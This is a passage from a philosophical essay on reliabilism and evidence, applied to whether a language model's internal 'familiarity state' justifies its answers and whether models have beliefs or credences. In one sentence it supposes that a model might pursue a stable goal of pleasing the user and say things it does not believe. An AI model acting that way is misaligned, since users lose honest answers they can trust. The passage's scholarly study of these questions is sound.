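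This judgment is harder to agree with than the one about the itch. Lyons allows that some thinkers might "see" in a single step that Sacagawea must have been pregnant, as we can see that two positions of a clock's hands are six hours apart. He presumes that the surgery needn't have made Sarah one of these thinkers. But the answer just comes to her too, and it isn't obvious why steps she isn't aware of should make her belief less justified than theirs.

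The familiarity state in the example occurs for hundreds of different names, and most of the answers that follow it are right, so it is clearly not like the itch. A comma that happened to set off one true answer would be an arbitrary trigger of the simplest kind, and so would a state that produced "Norwegian" whatever the question and happened to come up for a Norwegian. The model's procedure is general and works well on the test, which puts it with Truetemp and Sarah. Whether the state can justify the model's answers therefore depends on what we should say about those two cases.

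### Requiring evidence as well as reliability

One response is to keep reliability as a requirement and add evidence as another. In Comesaña's version, a person's belief that p is justified if and only if:

1. the person has evidence E;
2. the belief rests on E;
3. Pr(p | E) ≥ r, where r is some threshold;
4. the person has no larger body of evidence E′, including E, for which Pr(p | E′) < r.

The last condition stops people from picking out only the convenient part of what they know. Comesaña's example is someone who believes that Fred is over nine because Fred has grey hair, but who also knows that Fred has a condition that can turn hair grey early. The grey hair alone is no longer enough to support the belief. If the person also knows that Fred goes to college, the evidence as a whole supports the belief again.

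In 2010, Comesaña used the evidence requirement to explain what is wrong with Norman. The belief about the president just pops into Norman's head, so it doesn't rest on any evidence. This explanation works for BonJour's original story, but Beddor changes the story slightly so that each of Norman's clairvoyant beliefs comes with its own hunch, perhaps a mental image or a ringing in the ears. Norman now has a mental state to base his belief on. If only a genuine clairvoyant could be in that state, the objective probability that the president is in New York, given the state, could be 1. Norman then meets all four conditions, but his belief seems no better justified than before, and Truetemp's tone raises the same problem.

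Comesaña now holds that Pr must be an evidential probability, which measures how confident it is rational to be given the evidence. He can then deny that the tone supports the belief about the temperature, however strongly the two are correlated. But this leaves rational confidence unexplained, and Comesaña accepts that such a theory gives up Goldman's ambition of explaining justification in other terms. It also becomes hard to tell whether the familiarity state justifies a belief, since no test result could settle by itself what the state makes it rational to think.

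Goldman gave evidence a larger role in his later work. On the two-factor theory that Lyons discusses, evidence e justifies a belief h only if e is an input to a reliable process that results in h and e fits h, which roughly means that e makes h probable. Goldman argues for the theory by contrasting Shirley, who guesses how strongly e supports h, with Madeleine, who judges it by a practised skill. He thinks they do equally well on fit but only Madeleine also does well on process, so we need both factors to describe them.

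We can compare the cases to see how much each factor matters. The verdicts are from Lyons, who, like Goldman, understands fit as reliable indication.

| Case | Does the ground indicate the truth? | Is the process reliable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itch about Sacagawea | Yes | No | Unjustified |
| Chad | Yes | No | Unjustified |
| Novice birdwatcher | Yes | No | Unjustified |
| Shirley | Yes | No | Unjustified |
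| Madeleine | Yes | Yes | Justified |
| Henry and the real barn | No | Yes | Justified |
| Truetemp with the tone | Yes | Yes | Unjustified |
| Sarah | Yes | Yes | Unjustified |

Requiring only a reliable process gives the right verdict in every case except Truetemp and Sarah. Also requiring indication fixes neither case, because both already meet that requirement, and it gives the wrong verdict about Henry. Lyons concludes that indication contributes nothing.

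Goldman could reply that the tone doesn't fit a belief about the temperature. Lyons answers with a dilemma. If fit is the same for every possible thinker, the reply implies that no creature could ever be justified in forming beliefs about temperature from such a tone, which is hard to believe given that some animals find their way by echoes and others detect magnetic fields. If fit can vary between organisms and environments, as Goldman thinks, then fit is just reliable indication, and the tone reliably indicates the temperature.

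Lyons admits that an indicator theory does better in one kind of case, hallucination. A convincing hallucination starts inside the brain instead of in the eyes or ears, and beliefs that start that way are mostly false. Yet someone who has no idea that she is hallucinating seems justified in believing what she seems to see. Since hallucinations are rare, experiences like hers are still good indicators of what is there. Lyons would rather be wrong about hallucination than about Henry. He suspects we judge the hallucinating person generously because we assume that people with the same experiences must be equally justified, which reliabilists have to deny anyway.

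### Justification without evidence

Lyons's own solution gives evidence a smaller role. In *Precis of perception and basic beliefs* (Lyons, 2010), he distinguishes two easily confused principles. According to the Grounds Principle, every justified belief needs a ground that serves as the person's evidence for it. According to the Belief Principle, only beliefs can be grounds. Together, they imply that every justified belief rests on other beliefs. Lyons accepts the Belief Principle but rejects the Grounds Principle. On his view, an experience of a table causes the belief that there is a table but isn't evidence for it, and the belief can be justified without any evidence.

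Beliefs of this sort are basic, meaning that their initial justification doesn't depend on support from other beliefs. For a basic belief, reliability is enough. Other beliefs must come by reliable inference from justified beliefs. Lyons's theory needs an independent way to tell which beliefs are basic, because otherwise Norman could say that his was. His answer is that basic beliefs come from what he calls primal systems, when these work without drawing on other beliefs as premises. A primal system meets two conditions:

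- It is opaque, in that no conscious beliefs occur between its inputs and its outputs.
- It developed in the normal way, through a combination of learning and innate constraints.

Perceptual systems meet both conditions. Their inputs also come from sense organs and aren't under the person's direct control. Which beliefs count as basic depends on what the system delivers. For most people, "there's a table" is basic, while "there's an 1851 Chippendale table" takes further knowledge. Lyons hopes the same account will cover memory, introspection and intuition.

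Truetemp's implant is neither innate nor the result of learning. His belief about the temperature is therefore not basic, so it needs other beliefs to support it, and he has none. This also explains why finding out about the tone would help. The same goes for Sarah, and for Norman if we suppose he got his power from a neurosurgeon's prank or a recent encounter with radioactive waste. Lyons contrasts these cases with Nyrmoon, a member of an alien species that evolved clairvoyance and uses it as we use sight. Nyrmoon has never thought about whether his power is reliable, but Lyons finds it intuitive that his clairvoyant beliefs are justified.

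Beddor replies with the case of Nyrmoon's cousin Noramoon, who was born without the power but gained an even more reliable one from radioactive waste an hour later. On Lyons's theory, Nyrmoon is justified and Noramoon isn't. Beddor is inclined to think that they are equally justified, though he admits that readers may differ. He makes a related point against John Greco's proposal that a reliable disposition must be well integrated with the rest of a person's mind. If a surgeon replaces the cloudy lens in someone's eye without her knowing it, her new and sharper visual beliefs are surely justified, so a secret operation can't by itself prevent justification. Lyons could answer that the lens serves a visual system that developed normally, whereas Truetemp's device adds a separate system. But he says that we might decide the condition about development is unprincipled and drop it from a finished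 theory.

Lyons has other arguments besides Truetemp against treating experiences as evidence. He finds it plausible that zombies, imaginary beings that perceive and act as we do but have no conscious experience, could have justified beliefs about their surroundings. He also appeals to cases like the birdwatchers', where two people have the same experience but have learned different things. Finally, he points to a gap between sensation and perception. A person couldn't look over the low-level information in an experience and recognise that it picks out exactly the belief she ends up with. She reaches that belief through special mechanisms.

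Many people will still find it odd to deny that a tomato's red look is a reason to believe it is red. On Beddor's theory, the inputs to a thinker's reliable processes are reasons, so the red look is one. But then Truetemp's tone is also a reason, so Beddor has to find some other fault in Truetemp's belief.

### The objection that should have come

In 1986 Goldman suggested that Norman has a defeater. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would by now have had inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true when he checked them. Since he hasn't, he should conclude that he probably isn't clairvoyant. Similarly, Truetemp has plenty of evidence that people can't feel the temperature to half a degree, and no reason to think he is an exception.

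Beddor tests this suggestion with Baby Norman, who sees that his mother is there, hears that the dog is barking and learns by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. The baby has had no time to collect evidence about his power, or to learn that people who claim to be clairvoyant are usually cranks. Beddor is inclined to say that his clairvoyant belief is justified. Others feel that it is still less justified than his belief about the dog. But anyone who thinks the baby's clairvoyant belief is better justified than his adult counterpart's must attribute the difference at least partly to background information, because both have the same power.

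The same point weakens the comparison with Nyrmoon. Following Ghijsen's *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016), Beddor notes that we naturally imagine Nyrmoon has often used his power successfully and lives among others who have it. If we stipulate that he has no such experience, he seems much less clearly justified. So Lyons's pair of cases may not show that the origin of a power matters, since the cases differ in more than origin.

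A reliabilist who appeals to defeaters has to explain them without taking the notion of evidence for granted. Goldman originally proposed that a belief loses its justification if the person could also have used another reliable process that would have made her give up the belief. Beddor illustrates this with Dina, who sees a red sculpture in a gallery. A member of staff tells her that it is white and that hidden lights make it look red. The member of staff is mistaken, but Dina should still stop believing that the sculpture is red. Goldman's proposal gives this result, because Dina could have used the generally reliable process of believing what staff say.

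Goldman's account goes wrong when the curator arrives and explains that the member of staff was thinking of a different sculpture. Dina could still have used the process of believing the member of staff, so on Goldman's account she remains unjustified, even though the curator's explanation has restored her justification. The account also has trouble when a person has a reliable process available but no good reason to use it. In Beddor's example, Harry sees a tree in good light. He is also excellent at predicting what a certain sceptical philosopher would advise, and would stop believing in the tree if he thought about that advice. It seems wrong to say that he isn't justified in believing in the tree before he has thought about the advice.

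Beddor's alternative uses his account of reasons. Someone has a defeater if she has a reason to think that her belief is false or that its grounds don't indicate the truth. Harry has neither kind of reason. To handle the curator's testimony, Beddor adopts a method from the philosopher John Pollock that works in rounds. Three reasons stand in the first round: the sculpture's red look, the staff member's testimony and the curator's testimony. In each later round, a reason falls if a defeater for it stood in the round before. In the second round, the red look falls because of the staff member's testimony, and the staff member's testimony falls because of the curator's. In the third round, the red look stands again because its only defeater has fallen. Nothing changes in later rounds, so the red look still stands and Dina is justified.

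On this theory, Truetemp's tone gives him a reason to believe that it is 74.5 degrees. His knowledge of what people can and can't feel gives him a reason to distrust the tone, and nothing defeats that second reason. The tone is therefore a defeated reason, not an arbitrary trigger. An infant with the same implant would lack that knowledge, so its reason would be undefeated. Lyons would presumably say that the infant is unjustified, because on his theory the implant's origin matters. I doubt that anyone's intuition about the infant is firm enough to decide between the two theories.

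Ghijsen argues that the other reliabilist replies fail, and he also traces the trouble to defeat, specifically higher-order defeat, which concerns how a belief came about instead of what it is about. He explains this defeat by properly functioning monitoring mechanisms. This would make Norman's fault easier to understand, since he wouldn't have to go through Goldman's argument about what he would have noticed by now. A mind in good working order should react when a precise belief about a distant city arrives from nowhere. If Norman's doesn't, its monitoring has failed. Lyons discusses a similar failure in a physicist whose pride prevents him from hearing a colleague's crushing objection. The objection never becomes part of the physicist's evidence, but his belief still seems unjustified.

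### Accepting that Norman is justified

A reliabilist can also say that Norman is justified, a result BonJour finds absurd. Goldman never took this position, but one of his later ideas could help someone who does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people keep something like mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs, based on the track records they have observed. They call a belief unjustified if it comes from a process that resembles one on the bad list. Clairvoyance sounds like extrasensory perception, so people disapprove of Norman's belief even after hearing that his power is reliable. Their intuition might then reflect their lists more than whether Norman is justified.

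This is less convincing for Truetemp, because hardly anyone has a view about thermometers in the brain. It also doesn't explain the cases of Sarah and the tone, where the person's ignorance seems to matter more than any resemblance to a discredited power. Someone who takes the hard line has to accept all of these beliefs as justified, and may seem to be discussing accuracy instead of justification.

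In a 2026 survey of the debate, Beddor guesses that relatively few philosophers would now call themselves reliabilists without hesitation. He is cautiously optimistic about theories that, like his own, include reasons or evidence and then explain them in terms of reliability.

### What the replies imply for the model

If the familiarity state isn't itself a belief, then on Lyons's view it is never evidence in any of the three versions of the model. But the answer it leads to might still be justified in the way a perceptual belief is. Recalling a writer's birthplace is more like remembering than like working out when a baby was born, and Lyons allows that beliefs from memory may need no support from other beliefs. Version A also has rough counterparts of his two conditions. No conscious beliefs have to come between the name and the answer, and training shaped the link within a structure that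 the developers had already fixed. The familiarity state would then contribute to a reliable system, like the delay between the ears, without being a reason for anything.

Version B is harder to classify. A disk fault is neither learning nor an innate constraint, which suggests the link is like Truetemp's implant. But the fault only connected two parts that training had already built, so it might instead be like the new lens in an old eye. Version C meets the condition about learning as well as version A does, because Lyons doesn't ask what the learning rewarded. Its standing would depend on how reliable its process is when politicians are included.

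On Goldman's two-factor theory and on Beddor's, the familiarity state can be evidence even though it isn't a belief. In versions A and B it indicates that the answer will be right and feeds into a process that usually gives right answers. Beddor would also ask whether there are defeaters. A language model may well have been trained on a lot of text about language models making things up, and this could be a defeater, like Norman's knowledge that clairvoyants are usually cranks. The text might describe older and less accurate models, but misleading information can still be a defeater, as it was for Dina. On Beddor's theory, though, the text is a defeater only if the model has some reliable way of getting from it to doubts about its own answer.

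In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the response "I can't answer" is active by default, and known names suppress it. If that default works as a monitor, the familiarity state switches it off. The model named a paper that Andrej Karpathy hadn't written. If the default's function is to block such answers, this answer would have the same fault that Norman's belief has according to Ghijsen's monitoring account.

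## Whether a model has beliefs for evidence to support

Norman, Truetemp and Sarah all have beliefs, and philosophers disagree only about whether those beliefs are justified. A language model may not have any beliefs. If evidence is what supports beliefs, a system without beliefs has no evidence, however well its internal states track the truth. So far this report has treated the model's answers as substitutes for beliefs, and an objector can reject that substitution.

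### Thermometers and parrots

The philosopher Robert Brandom developed an influential version of the objection in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot is as accurate as a person. A thermometer with a loudspeaker could announce the temperature just as reliably. Brandom thinks neither knows anything, because neither can use its response as a reason. Unlike the parrot, a person who says a traffic light is red understands that it therefore isn't green and that drivers should stop. She may also take back her remark if someone points out that the sun was in her eyes.

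Greater accuracy wouldn't give the parrot knowledge, so good test results don't answer Brandom's objection. His objection differs from the better-known complaint that language models are "stochastic parrots", which reproduce statistical patterns because their training only rewards predicting the next word. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein reply to that complaint by arguing that representing the world may be a good way to predict words. A system continuing a physics textbook, for example, will do better if it represents some physics. Millière and Buckner add that the training goal doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. These replies don't answer Brandom's objection, which concerns what a response is connected to, whatever the training rewarded.

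A chatbot seems to do better than the parrot here. It can say what follows from a light being red, give reasons for its answer and withdraw the answer when a user objects. But for Brandom, someone who makes a claim also takes on a commitment, which she has to defend or give up when it conflicts with other things she says. Critics point out that language models sometimes agree with contradictory premises in different conversations. A speaker who accepts in one conversation that Henrik Ibsen was born in Skien, and in another that he was born in Bergen, has made little commitment to either claim.

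### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work for a language model because it has no use for the winnings. Researchers can, however, read and change a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking there for a state that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and helps determine the output. They propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

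Accuracy requires that the state mostly mark true claims as true, at least on subjects where we expect the model to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success. But researchers can only test this on settled facts, where true claims also tend to share many other properties, such as being easy to check online. In one case, probes that seemed to detect truth were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein had found in earlier work that accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had not picked up truth in general.

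Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs explain success better. Requiring accuracy is awkward for anyone interested in justification, because Renée, the victim of the deceiving demon, would fail an accuracy test on her surroundings even though nobody doubts that she has beliefs about them. And if researchers identify a model's beliefs partly by their accuracy, they can't count the accuracy of those beliefs on the same test as a separate finding. The condition still allows errors on other subjects, so version C could have accurate beliefs about writers and false ones about politicians.

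A coherent state must assign compatible levels of confidence to related claims. Suppose a probe reads a confidence of 0.9 for "Ibsen was born in Skien" and 0.7 for "Ibsen was not born in Skien". The two should add up to 1, so at least one reading doesn't measure belief. Rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the reading either, and the probe should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the readings for the two claims should still add up to 1. Coherence is a weak condition, though, because many other things are just as coherent as belief, such as a state that tracks what is true in some fictional world.

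Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. There is some evidence that current models don't meet this requirement. Researchers often treat a set of activations as a point in space and look for a direction that separates true claims from false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that this direction could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Such a model might still track the truth, but through separate representations for different kinds of claims instead of a single belief-like one. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include uniformity partly for our convenience, and it is less clear why a model would need it to have beliefs.

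The condition of use excludes internal states that have no effect on the model's behaviour. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Such tests are harder to interpret for beliefs than for grammar, because behaviour also depends on goals. For example, a liar and an honest speaker benefit equally from true beliefs, but use them to say different things.

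The familiarity state clearly isn't a belief-like representation of the answer, since it doesn't favour one birthplace over another. It could still be evidence, unless only beliefs can be evidence, as Lyons holds. But there must also be something for it to support. If the model has another state that marks "Ibsen was born in Skien" as true, the familiarity state might strengthen that mark. Or it might only remove a block on answering, as known names do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that case it seems to bear on whether to answer, or perhaps on a belief such as "I know this one", and not on where Ibsen was born.

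### Confidence that the methods may miss

Researchers often say that a model is, for example, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean such statements literally, and ask whether they are true. They think it is plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence in propositions, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

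They describe three methods for measuring a model's credence, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is in the claim. They can ask who directed the film 100 times and count how often the model names Fincher. Or they can ask whether the claim is true or false and take the probability the model gives to the word "True". If the model had a credence and all three methods worked, their results should roughly agree.

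Millière and Buckner summarise the problems with each. A stated confidence can vary because chatbots generate their words partly by chance. The results of counting answers depend on settings that users control, especially the "temperature", which makes unlikely words more or less common. Suppose a model gives three directors probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each name is a single token. At the standard temperature of 1, it names the first about 60 times out of 100. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the first director's share becomes 0.36/0.46, or about 78%. At a temperature of zero, the model always names the first director, even though its knowledge of cinema hasn't changed.

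Using the probabilities directly avoids this difficulty, but they are probabilities of words, and a credence concerns a proposition. A low probability for "David" might mean that the model has a low credence that David Fincher made the film, or only that it was likely to begin its answer with "The director was".

A model's stated confidence can also be useful without being a credence. Keeling and Street quote researchers who point out that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Its statements of 80% confidence would then be right 80% of the time without expressing any confidence of its own.

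This matters for accounts that explain evidence in terms of rational confidence. If the methods don't work, researchers can't tell how much the internal state changes the model's confidence, or whether the model has any confidence to change.

### Representations without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal representations of the world, but they consider it an open question whether models also have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

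They collect conditions for representation from different philosophical theories and argue that models meet all of them. A model's internal states carry information, affect the output, take part in recognisable reasoning and result from training, which is a kind of selection. Their structure also mirrors that of what they represent. As an example, they cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few reddish colours with the numbers that screens use to display them. GPT-3 could then match numbers to blue colours, which suggests that it represented how the colours relate to one another.

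Most theories of belief require more than this. One tradition, interpretationism, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker links the two, describing belief as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The rival tradition, representationalism, holds that beliefs are internal states with the right causal role, which usually includes guiding action. Interpretationists can point to programs that use language models to write software. These programs divide a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when a test fails, and this behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and intentions. But users set their goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that such agents often start each session with no memory of the last.

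They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can produce quite different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. If the second reply is right, the model has beliefs, but its answers don't always express them. Evidence might then support a belief the model never states, while its answer comes from the goal of pleasing the user.

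Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that people have a belief only if they ought to change it when they meet strong evidence against it, and that they can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it may seem unable to change its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to information in the conversation. So a model might have temporary beliefs that respond to evidence without having lasting ones. For example, suppose a model confuses an obscure novelist with a famous footballer of the same name. If a user explains the mistake, the model may withdraw its answer for the rest of the conversation but could make the same mistake in the next conversation.

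### Outputs that are evidence only for us

Perhaps we should drop the idea that a model has beliefs and treat its output like a rash, which can be evidence of a disease without being a claim about it. Cappelen and Dever call a position of this kind the "No-Content-Just-Evidence view" in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their example is a program that makes a light blink when a photograph shows a stop sign. On this view, the blinking has no meaning, but if the program is reliable, people can use it as evidence of a stop sign.

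Cappelen and Dever doubt that this will work. They question what the program really detects, and they object that without content there are no reasons. They imagine Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. She is entitled to a justification. But if the score doesn't mean that she is a high risk, there is no claim to justify, and if nothing inside the network has content, nothing inside it can serve as a justification.

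A supporter of the view could accept this. The bank would need to justify its own belief that Lucie is a high risk, and it could cite the network's record. Lucie couldn't get the network's reason, because the network wouldn't have one. That is a real disadvantage for her, since she can't learn from a good record what she could change. Cappelen and Dever also concede that their premise is controversial, because some philosophers think reasons are facts, which don't represent anything.

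They raise a related point in a dialogue between a philosopher and Alfred, an engineer who thinks that talk of content is just loose talk. Alfred compares his programs to hammers, which are useful without meaning anything. The philosopher replies that we use a hammer to do something but use a medical program to learn something, so we need to know what its output means. But we may only need to know what the output indicates, which may differ from what the words mean. Suppose a programmer, as a prank, makes a skin-cancer program print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" whenever it would otherwise have printed that a mole is probably malignant. A doctor who knows about the prank can still use the printout as evidence of cancer.

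Finally, Cappelen and Dever suggest that the two approaches may merge. A defender of the evidence view has to explain what makes a system reliable in new cases and how reliability relates to evidence. They conjecture that a satisfactory explanation would come very close to a theory of content. That is possible, since many theories of content start from what a state reliably indicates. But a theory of content also has to explain how a state can be mistaken, and evidence can mislead without being mistaken, as when a rash misleads a doctor.

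The two philosophers have since taken a much stronger position. They argued in 2025, as Millière and Buckner report, that we correctly describe language models as answering questions, and that answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions. This argument relies heavily on ordinary descriptions. We also describe a calculator as "saying" that 87 × 9 is 783, and few people conclude that it believes so.

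### Which states belong to the whole model

Even if a model has beliefs, some of its internal states may be too low-level to count as its evidence. When someone sees a tree, cells in her retina respond to light and help cause her belief that the tree is there. But she doesn't base that belief on the cells' activity, which she may know nothing about. Philosophers call such states subpersonal, because they belong to a part of the person rather than to the whole person. Lucie meets the same problem when she points to one unit in the bank's network, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that indicates about her. The bank tells her that no single unit indicates anything and that only the whole network assesses her.

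Affecting the output can't be enough to make a state belong to the whole model, since activity in the retina affects what a person says without being a state of the whole person. At the other extreme is Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", under which someone makes an inference only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. This resembles Lyons's requirement that a thinker appreciate how its evidence bears on the truth. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers find such conditions too demanding, because they would exclude unconscious reasoning and animal reasoning.

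As an alternative, Nicholas Shea distinguishes two kinds of computation. Some computations apply the same procedure whatever the subject, as when someone infers q from "if p then q" and p. Others depend on particular contents, as when a network learns to connect certain pixels with the label "dog". Connections of the second kind are typical of mere association. The link from familiarity to answering seems to be of this kind, because training could have set it without a general procedure for weighing reasons. This counts against calling the link an inference, but not necessarily against calling the familiarity state evidence, since Lyons's critics allow perceptual experiences to be evidence without inference.

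A less demanding test is how widely the system can use a state. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, the brain has many specialised processes and a shared space of limited capacity. Information in that space becomes available to many of these processes at once, including those that produce speech. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can often guess correctly where an object is, though they say they can't see it. The information guides their guesses, but without this wider access they can't cite it as a reason.

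Two models could differ in a similar way. In one, the familiarity state only switches off the refusal to answer. The other model also uses the state to decide whether to look a name up, to choose between "certainly" and "I think", and to reply when someone asks if it has heard of the writer. The state more plausibly belongs to the second model as a whole. It matters that the model itself can use the state in these ways. Goldstein and Levinstein mention "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle might put a state into words even if the model that contains it couldn't.

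Being available for verbal report is still neither necessary nor sufficient for being evidence. Animals and babies presumably have evidence they can't describe. And Truetemp could easily tell us about the tone he hears. Its availability makes the tone his in a way that the activity of his retina isn't, but doesn't make it support his belief.

It is also uncertain what counts as the whole. If each conversation creates a separate agent, two agents can share the same weights but have different evidence. The user's warning about the footballer would then be a defeater only for the agent that received it.

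### Support without belief

If language models have no beliefs, their answers can still be true or false, because English sentences have meanings whoever or whatever produces them. Cappelen and Dever imagine a monkey that happens to type "To be or not to be, that is the question". The sentence has a meaning even if the monkey didn't intend one. So we can say that an internal state supports an answer, in a minimal sense, if the model produces the answer partly because of the state, and if answers of that kind are usually true when they come from states of that kind in the conditions where people use the model.

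This is enough to distinguish the familiarity state from a comma that once happened to trigger a correct answer. It also lets us compare models. We could make the test stricter by requiring that an answer change when the conversation contains good reasons against it. A talking thermometer would fail the stricter test, since nothing anyone tells it affects its reading, but it would pass the basic one. Brandom would therefore say, largely correctly, that the thin sense captures only reliability.

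The thin sense doesn't require the model to recognize that the state bears on the truth of its answer. It also doesn't imply that the model ought to revise an answer that has lost its support. After Russell's letter, Frege ought to have given up his axiom, because he could see that it conflicted with other things he believed. If a model believes nothing, we can say that its answer has lost its support and that its developers should correct it, but not that the model was unreasonable to repeat it.

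## Arguments from origin: whether it matters how a state was acquired

In the thin sense of support, only the success rate of the model's answers counts, so versions A and B do equally well. Many people will feel that this leaves something out, because a link that developed from thousands of checked answers seems to deserve more trust than an identical link created by a disk fault.

Reliabilism does not by itself support this feeling, even though it takes a belief's history into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a historical theory, in contrast with "current time-slice" views, on which only the thinker's mental states at that moment matter. But the history that counts is the path from the question to the answer, which A and B share. Alston, in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, agrees that a belief's causal source matters, but he does not need to know how the source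 works as long as it turns inputs into mostly true beliefs. Anyone who wants to separate A from B has to explain why the origin of the source itself should matter.

### Native processes and acquired methods

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman distinguished processes, which are roughly the ways of forming beliefs that people are born with, from methods, which they acquire. Seeing shapes is a process, while long division and telling a flycatcher from a warbler are methods. A native process only has to be reliable. A method has to be reliable, and the person must have acquired it by a process that tends to yield reliable methods. The requirement on how it was acquired is second-order reliability.

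Suppose a man who never learned to take square roots finds a rule for it in the notebook of someone he knows to be hopeless at mathematics, and adopts it on a whim. The rule happens to be correct, so his answers are always right. He still seems no better justified than someone who guesses, because people who pick up rules this way usually get bad ones.

The requirement also separates a trained birdwatcher from Truetemp. The birdwatcher has checked her identifications against field guides and the opinions of better birdwatchers, and has dropped the habits that led her astray. Such learning tends to leave people with reliable habits. Truetemp got his power from a surgeon who could just as easily have given him a thermometer that read thirty degrees too high. However, this contrast depends on how we describe the surgery, since installing a tested thermometer might make people more accurate,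 although secret brain surgery generally doesn't.

Beebe (2004) also questions the contrast in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and new perceptual faculties*. People who gain a new perceptual faculty normally go through a long and difficult adaptation, in which they develop new neural circuits and skills. Truetemp's designers would have had to provide all of this as well as put a device under his scalp. Beebe thinks the story leaves out too much, and finds that readers who learn the missing details no longer think Truetemp's beliefs would be unjustified, perhaps because they are now imagining someone more like the birdwatcher.

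For the model, second-order reliability is how consistently its training produces reliable links between internal states and answering. Suppose the developers repeat version A's training on 200 fresh models, and 190 of them end up with a reliable link. They also let 200 random disk faults each connect some state to answering, and only two of those links are reliable. Version B's link is as reliable as version A's, but it comes from a source that succeeds 1% of the time instead of 95%. Version A therefore meets Goldman's requirement and version B doesn't. Whether version C meets it depends on which topics the developers test, since rewarding confidence works well where confident people are usually right.

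Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, doubts that learning has a success rate of its own. Goldman's programme requires us to test what Hatfield calls the "method-fixer" as well as the beliefs, but theories of learning do not constrain whether what people learn is true. He compares a human learner to a general-purpose machine that is only as reliable as its programming, which comes mostly from the surrounding culture. A society could teach its members concepts and beliefs that keep them ignorant, and they would learn these as easily as any others.

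This objection fits neural networks even better than it fits people. The same algorithm may have adjusted the weights in versions A and C, which differ because their answers were scored differently. We can still ask how reliable the algorithm is together with its data and scores, but then there is no obvious place to stop adding details about the training. The data came from people who had their own ways of learning, and a training procedure that works well on an encyclopedia may work badly on gossip.

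It is also unclear whether the model's link is native or acquired. The developers would say the model learned it, but the weights are already in place when each conversation starts, much as a baby's visual system already works at birth. If the link counts as native, Goldman's further requirement doesn't apply, and version B's link needs only to be reliable.

### Learned and unlearned responses

*Experience, plausibility, and evidence* (Poston 2024) quotes a 2006 passage in which Michael Bergmann draws a similar distinction between learned and unlearned responses to experience. A person forms a belief as a learned response to an experience only after finding out independently that such experiences go with the belief's being true. An experienced birdwatcher's instant identifications are learned responses. An unlearned response is hardwired or automatic and doesn't require the person to have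 found out anything first, though it may appear only at a certain stage of development.

Labelled training data, which include the right answers, provide an independent check but not the kind of discovery Bergmann requires. In version A, the training procedure compared the model's answers about birthplaces with a record of the facts that didn't depend on which names the model found familiar, so the check was independent in the way he wants. But he also requires that the discovery come before the response and that the person who has the response made the discovery. During training, each checked answer shifts the weights slightly, and at no point does the model discover that familiar names go with right answers and then begin to respond accordingly. The developers may have discovered this, but they aren't the ones who have the response.

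Taken literally, then, Bergmann's definition makes the link in version A unlearned, even though training produced it, and the link in version B too. People who sort day-old chicks by sex are a rough human parallel. They reputedly learn from a teacher's corrections without being able to say what they go by. If that is accurate, they too have a skill without a prior discovery, and most people would be reluctant to call it unlearned. A better definition might describe a learned response simply as one that independent checks have shaped. That would group version A with the birdwatcher and exclude version B.

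Poston thinks that origins matter only because people pick up evidence as they learn. He holds that an experience justifies a belief only if it is independently plausible that experiences of that type reliably indicate that the belief is true. For example, there are perhaps 10 to 15 yellow cardinals in the eastern United States, and about a million goldfinches for each of them. A glimpse of a yellow bird therefore does little to justify believing that it is a cardinal, unless the observer has other information that makes a cardinal plausible. Poston applies the same principle to Nyrmoon, the alien who grew up with clairvoyance. Nyrmoon had to learn to attend to distant events, recognise them and filter out the noise. Poston argues that he must have acquired evidence along the way that his clairvoyance gives a coherent and true picture of the world, so an alien with that upbringing but no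 such evidence is impossible.

Training seems to show that a model can learn to use a faculty without gaining evidence about it. Thousands of corrections can shape a model's weights without leaving it any record of them, or any state that represents how often it was right. Poston could consistently reply that such a model isn't justified, but he could no longer assume that learning to use a faculty always provides evidence about it.

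### Where the −1 came from

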